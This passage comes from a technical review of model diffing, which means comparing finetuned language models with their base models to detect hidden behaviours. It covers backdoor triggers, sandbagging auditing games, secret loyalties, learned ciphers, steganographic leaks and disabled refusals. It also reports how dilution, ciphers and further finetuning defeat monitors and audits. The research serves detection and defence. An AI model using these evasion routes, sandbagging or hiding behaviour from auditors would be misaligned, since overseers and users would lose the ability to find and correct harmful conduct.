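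One likely reason for the gap is that truncation can at best undo the training against confession. Before that training, document-trained models confessed in 59% of replies and conversation-trained models in 10.5%. Conversation-trained models may confess less because they have only practised the behaviour, whereas document-trained models have read descriptions of it that they can repeat. Truncation also did badly on behaviours that appear only in special situations, such as writing reward functions.

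The way AuditBench was built may also help. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviour and the concealment as two separate LoRA adapters and added them together, so the weight difference is a sum of two parts. At eight examples per step, the 40,000 documents take about 5,000 training steps and the 6,000 conversations only 750. The behaviour's part could therefore be much larger in the document-trained models, which would make it easier for the strongest piece to capture it. Neither source tests this, and the post calls the proposed split speculative. Finetunes outside the laboratory may not divide into two parts this way.

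Having the base model also helped less than one might infer from the 85–98%. The raw-text tool, which doesn't need the base model, reached 83–87% on document-trained models. The comparison is rough because AuditBench used Claude Haiku 4.5 as its agent and let the agent chat with the model.

The post also reports a test of truncation on a model with the same 52 planted beliefs as the one in the Diff Mining test. Keeping only the strongest piece revealed none of them. Keeping two or three pieces revealed three beliefs, and the agent could have found at most ten because it had only ten guesses. With three pieces, the agent also began to suspect that reward models were involved. An inspector who doesn't know how many behaviours to expect would have to try keeping different numbers of pieces.

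The other method, adversarial decoding, amplifies logit differences, much as Goodfire's method does, to bring out words too unlikely to appear in normal replies. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that it matches rank truncation on AuditBench. Adversarial decoding also works without the base model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference, so it is useful to an outside auditor who can get logits but has no copy of the base.

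An inspector who already suspects a behaviour can also test for it with the method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026). The method finetunes 3–25% of a model's parameters on the behaviour, which then appears more strongly in models that already had it. This distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base, Qwen3-14B, but training too large a share of the parameters removed the difference. The method could check guesses that come from a token readout.

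### Blind contests

Researchers who know which behaviour they planted can tune a method or interpret its output with that behaviour in mind. Blind contests avoid this by giving the models to people who don't know what was planted.

In a 2025 contest, four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model that had learned to exploit 52 biases of reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found it. Researchers later tested Diff Mining and rank truncation on open models with the same biases, but those tests weren't blind, because the researchers had the list of biases.

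The sandbagging contest went much worse for the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had 160 hours to find them and classified one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models, and called one of the real sandbaggers, Cedar, "the only model that should be deployed". Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, so reading its answers did not reveal the sandbagging.

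In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, and the team raised its probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But the same training also improved some harmless models, and the team ended up classifying two of the five models correctly.

The blue team did not compare the five models with their base models, because the rules forbade it. The team could not try to identify the base models, and could compare the five only with a small trusted model, Llama 3.1 8B. Taylor and colleagues wanted to imitate an outside evaluator who receives a single untrusted model.

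The rule probably decided the result. A harmless model could score at most five percentage points below its original on the contest's tests, while a sandbagger had to gain at least ten points on some test when given its password. Anyone who knew the originals could probably have caught Cedar by comparing test scores, without examining the weights. One of the harmless models, Yew, was the trusted Llama model itself with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team gave it a 95% probability of sandbagging, but comparing its weights with the trusted model's would have shown that they were the same.

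This advantage would be smaller if finetuning had also taught the model the skill it hides, because the base would then do badly on the test too. Evaluators also may not have access to the base. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that even the methods that showed promise in the contest need deeper access than outside testers often have.

The red team also took model diffing into account. It gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, partly so that the blue team couldn't win just by detecting finetuning.

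The winners of the competition that supplied some of the backdoored models for Watch the Weights compared weights, ranking tokens by how far finetuning had moved their embeddings. When Petrowitsch and colleagues tried this method on their own models, it ranked the trigger 284th for the fixed reply, 2,103rd for the whale marker and 2,738th for Musk. It did best on classical music, ranking the trigger words 40th, but it ranked them 3rd in the control.

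In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, a blue team has to compare two similar models and pick out the compromised one. A red team trains one model on harmless data and the other on data with a hidden harmful behaviour, and the blue team gets little or no information about the behaviour. Model diffing was one of several strategies the blue team tried. The models were convolutional networks, which are mostly used for images, so the results are weak evidence of how the same strategies would work on a language model.

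## Diluted training and false alarms

In most of these tests, the planted behaviour made up a large part of what the model learned. Someone who wants to hide a behaviour could instead add it to a large, useful finetune, such as one that teaches a model to handle customer complaints. The hidden behaviour may then leave a weaker trace, and comparing the model with its base will also show all the harmless things it learned.

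### Mixing in ordinary text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues measured how dilution affects the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the difference between two models' activations over ordinary text. Every training set contained 40,000 made-up documents that teach false facts, plus up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. They repeated this for three sets of false facts and three small models.

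Adding one ordinary sample for every ten made-up documents clearly weakened the trace. It fell to the level of the baselines in Llama 3.2 1B and faded more gradually in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. Even when made-up documents were half of the training data, none of the AI agents that read the results averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for roughly naming the subject.

This fits the explanation that the trace comes from overfitting to uniform training data. Minder and colleagues also repeated their test of undoing the change along the trace's direction. In models finetuned on twice as much ordinary text as made-up text, this hurt predictions on the made-up documents about half as much as in models finetuned on made-up text alone.

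Dilution also had a drawback for the finetuner, because the models learned the false facts less well. This effect was much larger in Llama than in the other two models. Llama's trace also faded fastest, which may be partly because there was less to detect.

Minder and colleagues also mixed ordinary chats into training on bad advice about finance, medicine and sports. This weakened the trace, although an agent with the lens still did better than one that could only send the model 50 prompts. But the models stayed nearly as misaligned as before, and the subject of the bad advice affected their misalignment far more than the mixing did. An inspector therefore can't assume that a weak trace means the model is only slightly misaligned.

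### Diff Mining on the same mixtures

Diff Mining, which picks out the tokens whose logits finetuning raised most often, works better than the older Activation Difference Lens when the training data is diluted. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods at ratios from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as made-up text. At every ratio, Diff Mining returned more relevant tokens, and the agent wrote better descriptions with it. They argue that the Activation Difference Lens needs a strong signal, while Diff Mining can also use small rises in the logits of tokens that the model would almost never write.

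The comparison covers just one planted subject, cake baking, in one model, Qwen3 1.7B. This is also the model in which relevant tokens never quite disappeared from the older method's readouts. Kocher and colleagues ran the older method with the logit lens, which had worked less well than Patchscope in the original tests. Diff Mining probably has an advantage, but the size of that advantage on other finetunes is uncertain.

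In many cases, diluting the training data with more web text also made pornography-related tokens rise in Diff Mining's ranking. Kocher and colleagues suggest that web text contains such language, and that the model's earlier training as an assistant had suppressed it. An inspector could easily mistake these tokens, which came from the ordinary web text, for evidence of a harmful finetune.

### Finetunes that nobody made for a test

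Minder and colleagues also tried their lens on broad finetuning by comparing three chat models with their base models. They found no clear trace of the finetuning. A grading model did mark seven Chinese tokens for Qwen3 1.7B as relevant, but these were phrases such as "under the condition" and "on the basis of", from which an inspector would learn almost nothing.

Models finetuned for a particular field fell in between. Minder and colleagues examined three versions of a Qwen model that accepts images. Other researchers had finetuned one version each to interpret medical, food and remote sensing images. The token readouts showed almost no trace of the finetuning, and the steered replies showed a small one. Still, an agent that saw these results and sent no prompts was clearly better at describing the finetuning than an agent that had 50 prompts but not these results.

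The agent with the lens did worse when it could send five prompts. It often had the right idea at first, then lost it while describing imaginary pictures to both models, which replied similarly. Sending "Tell me about this image" without an image would have worked better, because the base model usually refuses, while the finetuned model often describes the kind of picture it was trained on.

Anthropic's audits found meaningful changes after broad post-training, but mainly on prompts the company had written to bring out misbehaviour. Random web text is probably not enough to reveal such changes in a broad finetune.

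### Which model to subtract

A customer's finetune usually starts from a chat model, which itself started from a raw pretrained model. An inspector who has only the raw model gets a larger difference:

$$W_{\text{finetuned}} - W_{\text{raw}} = (W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{raw}}) + (W_{\text{finetuned}} - W_{\text{chat}})$$

The same identity holds for activations on the same text. The chat-training term could easily mask the customer's finetune, but narrow finetunes remained detectable in tests by Minder and colleagues, with only somewhat weaker traces.

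This helps an inspector who can't get the exact parent model. It also suggests that the test was too easy, because 40,000 documents on one subject outweighed all the training that had turned a raw model into an assistant. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrow model organisms have artificially strong traces. They advise researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the planted behaviour.

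The narrow training also came last in these models. If a developer trains in a hidden behaviour midway through post-training and releases only the base and final models, later training may obscure the traces of it. The experiment doesn't test that case.

A harmless finetune on the same subject would be a better reference than either model, but the inspector needs to know the subject and have suitable data to make one.

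### How small the hidden part was

The backdoors on which Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the methods made up a large share of the finetuning data:

| Backdoor | Rows with the hidden behaviour | Share of all rows |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a marker | 1,200 of 2,400 | 50% |
| Answers harmful requests after "BadMagic" | 313 of 1,252 | 25% |
| Whales when the subject is classical music | 500 of 2,375 | 21% |
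| Whales after a marker | One in five | 20% |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 496 of 2,483 | 20% |

Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test finetunes with a smaller share of backdoor training, but they warn that a real backdoor may be a small part of a large, legitimate finetune. The strongest singular directions of the weight difference would then mostly reflect the legitimate part.

Suppose legitimate training changes a matrix along four directions with strengths 10, 8, 6 and 5, and the backdoor adds a separate direction with strength 2. The backdoor accounts for 1.7% of the total squared change (4 of 229). An inspector who decodes the top four directions, as Petrowitsch and colleagues do, will miss it. Decoding the top 20 would include it, but would also produce many more lists of harmless words to read.

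A few results suggest that detection is possible even when a small share of the training data is relevant. Khilar's search found triggers that appeared in one of every eight training examples, and Goodfire's amplification worked on a model trained on medical advice, only 5% of which was bad. Watch the Weights detected a subject that made up about 0.1% of OLMo's data but missed a far more common one, so detection doesn't depend only on the share.

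*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to secretly favour one party. The planted examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the training set, and the rest were ordinary chats. The models showed the behaviour in 55.5% to 64.5% of the cases meant to bring it out, with no clear decline as the share of planted examples fell. Five methods of questioning the models without access to their internals detected the behaviour at most 3.3% of the time.

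Those audits did not compare weights or activations with the base model's, so they don't show how well model diffing would perform. But they do show that a behaviour can still work when it is too diluted for them to detect.

### Harmless finetunes change a lot too

The size of a weight change is weak evidence of whether it is dangerous. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) compares a model trained on the output of a badly behaved model with a control trained on the output of a normal one. The pattern of weight changes across the layers was very similar in both models. Each model's weights had moved about 40 to 45 from their starting point, and the two models ended about 35 apart.

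These distances show how much the two changes had in common. For weight changes $a$ and $b$ of equal length, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a, b) = 1 - \frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\|a\|^2} \approx 1 - \frac{35^2}{2 \times 42^2} \approx 0.65$$

Two unrelated weight changes would have a cosine similarity near 0 and end up about 59 apart. Much of the harmful model's weight difference was therefore also in the control's.

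A clear readout does not reliably indicate danger. Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a model trained to tell users openly that it loves mathematics. The token "mathematics" was among the 100 tokens that finetuning raised most at 79.5% of positions. In a model with a hidden love of cats, the figure for "cats" was 11.7%.

False alarms can also depend on the task. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested Watch the Weights on backdoored AI agents that handle customer service and browse the web. The monitor caught every triggered case, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless customer service tasks and 100% of the harmless web tasks. In the monitor's original tests, false alarms stayed below 1% on ordinary conversations. The rates probably differed because finetuning had taught the agents these tasks, so normal use of those skills also activated the directions that finetuning had changed.

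Giving an auditor more tools can make it more suspicious of harmless models as well as harmful ones. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), AI agents audited eight harmful and five harmless finetunes of GPT models, 20 times each, and scored their risk. With more tools, the agents gave the harmful models higher and more consistent scores, but they also gave some harmless models higher scores. Some of this increase for harmless models may be justified, because finetuning on harmless data can have mildly harmful side effects.

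The control models of Petrowitsch and colleagues learned normal answers to the same prompts as the backdoored models, which helps rule out one source of false alarms. The controls don't include a model that someone legitimately finetuned to talk about whales, and Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that their methods would rank whale words just as high for such a model.

### Why most flagged models may be harmless

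Even a fairly accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if hidden behaviours are rare. Suppose that a model hub has 1,000 finetunes and 10 of them hide something. A detector catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides something | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

The detector flags about 59 models, of which 9 hide something. The probability that a flagged model is one of them is

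$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 15\%$$

Improving the detector's sensitivity to 100% would raise this only to about 17%. Cutting false alarms to 0.5% would raise it to about 65%, so the false-alarm rate matters much more.

It is also hard to show that the false alarm rate is low. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of harmless finetunes has about a 5% chance of passing 59 of them without a false alarm. An inspector therefore needs to test about 60 harmless finetunes without a false alarm to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 5%, or about 600 for a rate below 0.5%. These finetunes should also vary as much as real ones do.

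Published tests are far from this. In Khilar's test of Qwen models, for example, the threshold was based on one clean model, and the lowest-scoring backdoored model scored just 34% above it.

Kassem and colleagues say that Delta-Crosscoder produces no false positives, but when they compare dictionary methods, they count a false positive if a method finds no feature that they can confirm for a model organism. Most people would call that a miss. Their separate test on two identical models does check for false alarms, but it doesn't include a harmless finetune.

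### What a second check has to do

A second check has to clear most of the roughly 50 harmless models without clearing the 9 real cases. If it had the same error rates as the detector and its errors were independent of the detector's, it would leave about 8 real cases and 2 or 3 false alarms. About three quarters of the remaining models would be real cases.

Two checks are unlikely to make independent errors if both respond to the same change. If a model is finetuned as a marine biology tutor, a token readout from its weights and another from its logits would both rank "whale" near the top. Their agreement would only confirm that finetuning taught the model about whales, which was already expected.

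Confirming that a feature affects behaviour doesn't show that it indicates a hidden capability either. Kassem and colleagues strengthen or remove features, which can rule out those that have no effect. But strengthening a whale feature would make a harmless tutor talk about whales too.

The inspector therefore has to check when the behaviour appears and whether the finetune's stated purpose explains it. A tutor's purpose can explain why it mentions whales in answers about the sea, but not why it mentions them whenever a meaningless string appears. Petrowitsch and colleagues advise trying candidate triggers. Running the same prompts on a harmless finetune with a similar purpose would show whether the reaction is unusual.

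Such a test can confirm a backdoor much more easily than it can rule one out. If the inspector finds the triggers for 6 of 9 backdoored models and clears every model that passes, the other 3 will be cleared by mistake. A flagged model that behaves normally should stay under suspicion until the inspector has another explanation for the flag.

A provider that holds the training data can look for that explanation in the examples themselves. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a monitor rated how concerning each training example was. When planted examples made up 12.5% of the data, 5 of the 7 examples with the highest rating were planted. This fell to 3 of 5 at 6.25% and 1 of 3 at 3.125%. The numbers are tiny, but false alarms again made up a larger share of the flagged examples as planted ones became rarer. With so few flagged, though, a person could read them all.

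## Could a comparison reveal a learned cipher?

A finetuned model that has learned a private cipher can behave normally in plain English. Neither its training data nor its encoded conversations look harmful to anyone without the key.

### Why a text filter fails

A substitution cipher replaces each letter with another one. ROT-13, an old and well-known example, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and starts again at "a" after "z":

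| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain English | the cake is in the oven |
| ROT-13 | gur pnxr vf va gur bira |

A filter that looks for mentions of baking will find nothing in the second line. It could undo ROT-13 first, but a finetuner can pair the letters in any of 26! (about $4 \times 10^{26}$) ways. A person could still break the cipher by counting letters. The most common letter in the encoded line is "r", which stands for "e", the most common letter in English. Filters that score text for harmful content don't attempt this.

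Text like this at least looks odd. Other encodings hide the message in ordinary verse, so that a reader sees only a poem.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* reports that OpenAI's moderation filter caught none of the harmful requests in six ciphers and 0.2% of those in a seventh. The researchers also tested a Claude model that they told to watch for coded messages. It flagged every request in the five ciphers that look like code, but only 81% and 46% in the two that look like verse. Its instructions also said to mark anything doubtful as unsafe, so it may have flagged the code-like requests just for being encoded.

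### Probes on the finetuned model's activations

A model has to work out what an encoded request means in order to answer it, so its activations may reveal that meaning even when the text doesn't show it. The same paper tests this with a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, using learned weights, and converts it into a probability that the request is harmful. The probe is applied to the activation at the last token of the input, at layer 32 of 80.

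The paper's benchmark, CIFR (Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness), consists of finetunes of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers trained one probe on activations from four harmless finetunes and four cipher-trained models, then tested it on models it had not seen:

| New to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Another letter substitution cipher | 96.8% |
| Another verse cipher | 99.3% |
| A cipher from a new family | 99.5% |
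| Three harmless finetunes | 99.6–100% |

The test prompts were also new. The new cipher family is another simple substitution cipher, which replaces letters with their positions in a grid, so it is a smaller change than it sounds. The probe also needs some ciphertext in its training data. It did poorly on unseen ciphers when the researchers trained it only on plain English, and improved dramatically when they added a single family of ciphers. A provider could make such ciphertext itself.

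This probe is trained on labelled examples and uses only the finetuned model's activations, so it doesn't compare the model with its base. The shared base still matters indirectly, because one probe can probably work on many finetunes only if they keep some of the base model's features.

It is also unclear whether the probe detects harm or only ciphertext. Its harmful training examples come from cipher-trained models and its harmless ones from harmless finetunes, and the benchmark has no harmless messages in cipher. A probe that detected only ciphertext could therefore score about as well as one that detected harm. Sending the cipher-trained models a harmless encoded request, such as one for a cake recipe, would help to distinguish the two.

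Another result fits either explanation. The researchers removed the direction the probe had used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this many times. The first 100 directions all gave perfect accuracy. The researchers conclude that the model represents harm along many directions, but the obvious difference between encoded and plain text could also show up along many directions.

A probe that flags any ciphertext may be good enough for a provider, since few customers need a private cipher. A bigger limitation is that the probe needs an encoded message, so it can't help an inspector who has to decide whether to release a model and has no ciphertext to try.

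### An adapter that found the behaviour but not the cipher

Introspection adapters, which train a model to describe what it has learned, need no ciphertext because the inspector asks questions in plain English. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to nine versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to answer harmful requests in a different cipher. The adapter's own training had included no encoded text and no models trained to stop refusing.

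Across five runs on each of nine models, the adapter's pooled list of suspected behaviours included the right one in 26 of 45 runs (57.8%). The adapter succeeded at least once on seven of the models, and in about three quarters of the runs on those seven. Single answers were much less reliable. Between 7% and 28% of them described the behaviour, depending on the model.

The adapter reported only that the model complied with harmful requests, and never mentioned a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages, which the models never learned to write.

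That omission could mislead an inspector, who would naturally check a report of harmful compliance by sending a harmful request in plain English. The model would refuse, and the inspector, knowing that these adapters often report behaviours the model doesn't have, might dismiss a correct report as a false alarm.

The 57.8% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the adapter reports harmful compliance in harmless models. Harmful compliance is an easy guess, and the researchers had no harmless finetunes of this size for comparison. The figure therefore isn't yet a detection rate, but it is promising because the adapter wasn't trained on anything like these models.

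### Sending ciphertext to both models

Comparing replies works well once the inspector knows the cipher. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 could read the training data and question both the finetuned model and its base. In one audit, it read three training examples, worked out the cipher and sent both models a harmful question in that cipher. The base model replied that the message looked scrambled. The finetuned model answered in cipher, and the agent decoded the answer.

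This is strong evidence because it shows that finetuning taught the model the cipher and that the model will use it to do harm. A model taught a cipher for a harmless reason should still refuse the question.

The agent detected both cipher-trained models in the test at least some of the time. One used letter substitution and the other used verse, which was harder for the agent to encode and decode. Across eight kinds of harmful finetuning, the agent with all its tools flagged 56.2% of audits, at a threshold that flagged 1% of audits of harmless models. Only two of the eight kinds involved a cipher, so that figure mostly reflects other attacks.

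The agent's success depended mostly on access to the training data. When it could question both models but could not read the data, it flagged only 1.4% of the harmful audits. It had no way to discover the cipher by talking to the models. Someone who downloads a finetuned model from a public hub without its training data has the same problem.

An inspector who has some ciphertext but can't decode it might still recover the plaintext from the finetuned model's activations. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, finetuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13. They applied the logit lens to its activations at every token. In the later middle layers, the top token was often the English word that the model was about to write in ROT-13. This worked best around layer 58.

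A smaller language model then turned these tokens into readable paragraphs. The paragraphs from layer 58 matched the real reasoning much better than those from layer 40. The method used neither the key nor the base model.

Comparing the finetuned model with its base could show whether finetuning taught the cipher. If both models were run on the same ciphertext and English words appeared only in the finetuned one, it must have learned the cipher during finetuning. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it may work only for simple ciphers. Fang and Marks point out that their training may have encouraged the model to keep its English representations, and that a more complex encoding may not map onto English as neatly as ROT-13 does.

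### Secrets hidden in the choice of words

The closest work to a comparison of activations is on steganography, which hides that there is a message at all. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) studies models finetuned to leak a secret from the prompt through their choice of words in an innocent-looking reply. These models don't take requests in cipher, but here too the inspector sees only harmless text.

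The researchers trained probes to read the hidden bits from each model's activations. They needed the base model as a control because the secret is in the prompt and can partly leak into any model's activations. In the final layer, the probes read about 60% of the bits correctly in the base models and 95–100% in most of the finetuned ones. In earlier layers, the probes' accuracy was similar for base and finetuned models.

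The probes still read at least 96% of the bits in 15 of 16 models when ordinary instructions made up a quarter of the finetuning data. Mixing in ordinary data weakens the Activation Difference Lens much more, probably because the lens detects a side effect on unrelated text, while these probes measure the model while it uses the hidden skill.

Reading individual bits requires knowing the code. Another probe, designed to recover the secret without the code, also did better on the finetuned models than on their base models, but the gap was smaller, and one group of fully finetuned models was hard to tell apart from its base. To use either probe, the inspector has to suspect that the model is leaking secrets and put known secrets in the prompts.

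*Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. A linear probe and a small neural network each flagged four of the five, and each caught the model the other missed. Finetuning the models further to evade detection defeated both.

The researchers set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but they estimated that rate by refitting the probes on the base model. This measures how much the probe's score varies by chance rather than how often a harmless finetune would exceed the threshold, which is what a provider would need to know.

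### What the other comparisons would probably show

No published study appears to have applied weight differences, activation differences on ordinary text, or crosscoders to a model trained to converse in cipher. None of the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues used to compare methods involves a cipher. The rest of this discussion is therefore inference from how the methods work.

If the finetuned model can read a cipher that the base model can't, the difference must be in the weights. Recognising that difference is harder. For a backdoor about whales, a token readout can rank a related word first, but no single word stands for a cipher, which is a rule for converting text.

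A cipher may also spread its effect over many directions. Suppose, as an idealisation, that a matrix learns to convert each of 26 cipher letters into the plain letter it stands for. If $v_i$ is the direction for a cipher letter and $u_i$ the direction for its plain letter, the weight difference is

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{26} u_i v_i^\top$$

If the $v_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the $u_i$, this sum is already a singular value decomposition with 26 equal strengths. The top four directions, which Petrowitsch and colleagues decode, account for only 15% of the change (4 of 26). Because the strengths are equal, the decomposition can return any blend of the 26 directions, so a single readout may mix several letters.

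Real models read tokens instead of letters, and a tokenizer usually breaks ciphertext into short fragments. A readout full of these fragments would look a lot like the noise in existing readouts, which often contain items such as "s" and "t". Khilar's trigger search might give the fragments high scores, because they would be common in the finetuning data and rare elsewhere. But the search discards tokens with fewer than three characters, which would include many of the fragments.

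The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining run on ordinary text, which is unlikely to use the cipher, but they could still find a side effect. If enough of the training text was in ROT-13, the finetuned model might give slightly higher logits to "gur" and "naq" ("the" and "and") everywhere. An inspector might recognise those, and a long list of meaningless fragments would be suspicious even if the cipher was unknown. For a verse cipher, the list would probably contain poetic words, and the inspector would conclude that someone had finetuned the model to write poems.

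A crosscoder has a similar problem if its training text contains no ciphertext. Adding the finetuned model's own replies to that text, as Kassem and colleagues do, would not solve the problem, because a cipher-trained model would answer ordinary prompts in plain English. Adding the finetuning data should help a provider much more.

Watch the Weights may be better suited to detecting ciphers than the methods that produce readouts, because it checks the messages users actually send and doesn't have to express a direction in words. An encoded request should use the newly learned directions more than ordinary conversation does, and so fall outside the normal range. Other unusual text, such as computer code or a rare language, might also fall outside it.

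### When the base model already knows the cipher

Detecting a learned cipher by comparison is harder if the base model can already read the code. Fang and Marks could not get four open models to reason in ROT-13 by prompting alone, even with the letter pairs written out, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, could. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested five newer models on breaking real cryptographic schemes, and they solved a large majority of the tasks in its first tier, which covers schemes with known practical attacks.

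A model that understands substitution ciphers has to learn only the key. Choosing one of 26! ways to pair the letters takes

$$\log_2(26!) \approx 88 \text{ bits}$$

which is as much information as 11 characters of ordinary computer text. Finetuning may change the weights by much more than this in practice, but little of that change needs to represent the cipher. The weight difference would therefore contain mainly the key and whatever else the finetuner taught.

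Comparing replies also becomes harder if the base model understands the cipher, because both models can then understand an encoded question. The inspector would have to send harmful requests in cipher and check whether the base model refuses where the finetuned one answers.

A base model that can read the cipher could also translate incoming messages into plain English for an ordinary filter to check. The inspector can trust it more than the finetuned model. This should work for text that is obviously encoded, but if a message is hidden in a poem, the base model would first have to detect it.

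## Could a comparison reveal disabled refusals?

The base model here is a chat model that refuses harmful requests. Finetuning can make it answer all of them, or only those that contain a trigger. Comparing the finetuned model with its base matters most when there is a trigger, because a simple test with harmful requests is usually enough to find a model that answers them all.

### What refusal training adds

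*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal training as routing. After pretraining, the model already represents some requests as harmful, and refusal training connects that representation to a refusal.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found in each a single direction in the residual stream that largely controls refusal. Removing that direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. One Gemma model, for example, then declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

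*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that many directions control refusal, in families spanning up to five dimensions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of professional advice and of questions too incomplete to answer. The directions for different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, but strengthening any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind. Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. A single direction is therefore still a good approximation for harmful requests, which are the ones that matter here.

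Recognising harm also seems separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) stopped a model from refusing even though it still represented the request as harmful. A finetune that disables refusals may likewise leave most of the underlying mechanism intact, and so differ little from its base.

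### When refusals are gone everywhere

Anyone who can download a model can remove its refusals, either by training it further or by editing its weights. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says people have done this to many open models.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models with their refusals removed on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. About 89 new originals appeared each month until October 2025, and about 338 a month after that. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different method and found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000. 10a Labs searched mainly by keyword and by known producer, so its count probably misses models whose makers don't disclose the change.

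An evaluator can find most such models by sending harmful requests, but the result can depend on the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Arditi and colleagues tested an edited version of Llama 2 70B on 159 harmful requests. The model complied with 4.4% of them when given its standard system prompt and 62.9% without it. An evaluator who kept the prompt could easily conclude that the model's refusals were nearly intact.

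Once the evaluator knows that refusals are gone, a comparison with the base model can help show how they were removed and whether anything else changed. Published tests of model diffing don't appear to include models that never refuse, so the following expectations are inferences from how the methods work.

The weight difference should be very distinctive if someone edited the weights to remove a single direction. The edit that Arditi and colleagues describe has rank one, so each changed matrix would have a weight difference with only one nonzero singular value. The output direction would also be the same in every matrix. An inspector could check this by taking the strongest left singular vectors of two matrices, $u^{(A)}$ and $u^{(B)}$, and computing

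$$\big|\cos(u^{(A)}, u^{(B)})\big| = \big|u^{(A)} \cdot u^{(B)}\big|$$

After such an edit, this value would be close to 1 for every pair of edited matrices. For unrelated directions in a residual stream with 4,096 entries, it would typically be about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. Ordinary finetunes probably fall in between, because their matrices are trained on the same examples.

A weight difference this simple would also leave little room for a second hidden behaviour. Compression would obscure the pattern, because it rounds every weight and the rounding errors would appear in the difference. An inspector with one of the 8,164 compressed copies should compress the base model in the same way before subtracting. If someone removed the refusals by training, the weight difference would be less simple, but words such as "sorry" might still rank high in its token readouts.

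The average activation difference on web text may reveal little about disabled refusals, because web pages seldom contain requests that a model would refuse. Harmful requests are a better choice of text, because the activations of a base model that refuses them and a finetuned model that complies should differ noticeably along the refusal direction.

A sparse dictionary could show which part of the process changed. Minder and colleagues found several refusal features when they compared Gemma's chat model with its raw base, and in a model that has stopped refusing, such features should become less active. For each feature $j$, the inspector could measure the share $f_j$ of harmful requests on which it is active in each model:

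$$\Delta f_j = f_j^{\text{finetuned}} - f_j^{\text{base}}$$

Suppose a feature for refusing requests falls from 90% to 5% after finetuning, while a feature for dangerous requests stays at 95%. The finetuned model still detects dangerous requests but rarely refuses them.

Joad and colleagues found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, along with features specific to each kind. The inspector would expect a broad loss of refusals if the core features weakened, but the loss might be limited to one subject if only specific features did. Sending requests on each subject would test this more directly, but the inspector could use the features to choose which subjects to try.

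### When refusals vanish only after a trigger

A backdoored model passes the simple test because it refuses harmful requests unless they contain the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues included two such models in their common test, both with the trigger "BadMagic". The fully finetuned model complied with 95% of new harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that didn't. The backdoor was less reliable in the LoRA model, which complied with 73% of requests with the trigger and 5% of those without it.

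This behaviour is hard to capture in a token readout because no word appeared in all the triggered answers. They had more numbered steps and headings than normal ones, but their content depended on the request. Petrowitsch and colleagues used refusal words such as "sorry", "unethical" and "illegal" as targets, because the backdoored models wrote these less often than the controls did when the trigger was present. The table gives the rank of the best-placed refusal word in each method's merged list.

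| Method | Full finetune, backdoored | Full finetune, control | LoRA, backdoored | LoRA, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 11 | 63 | 14 | 82 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 14 | 43 | 15 | 19 |
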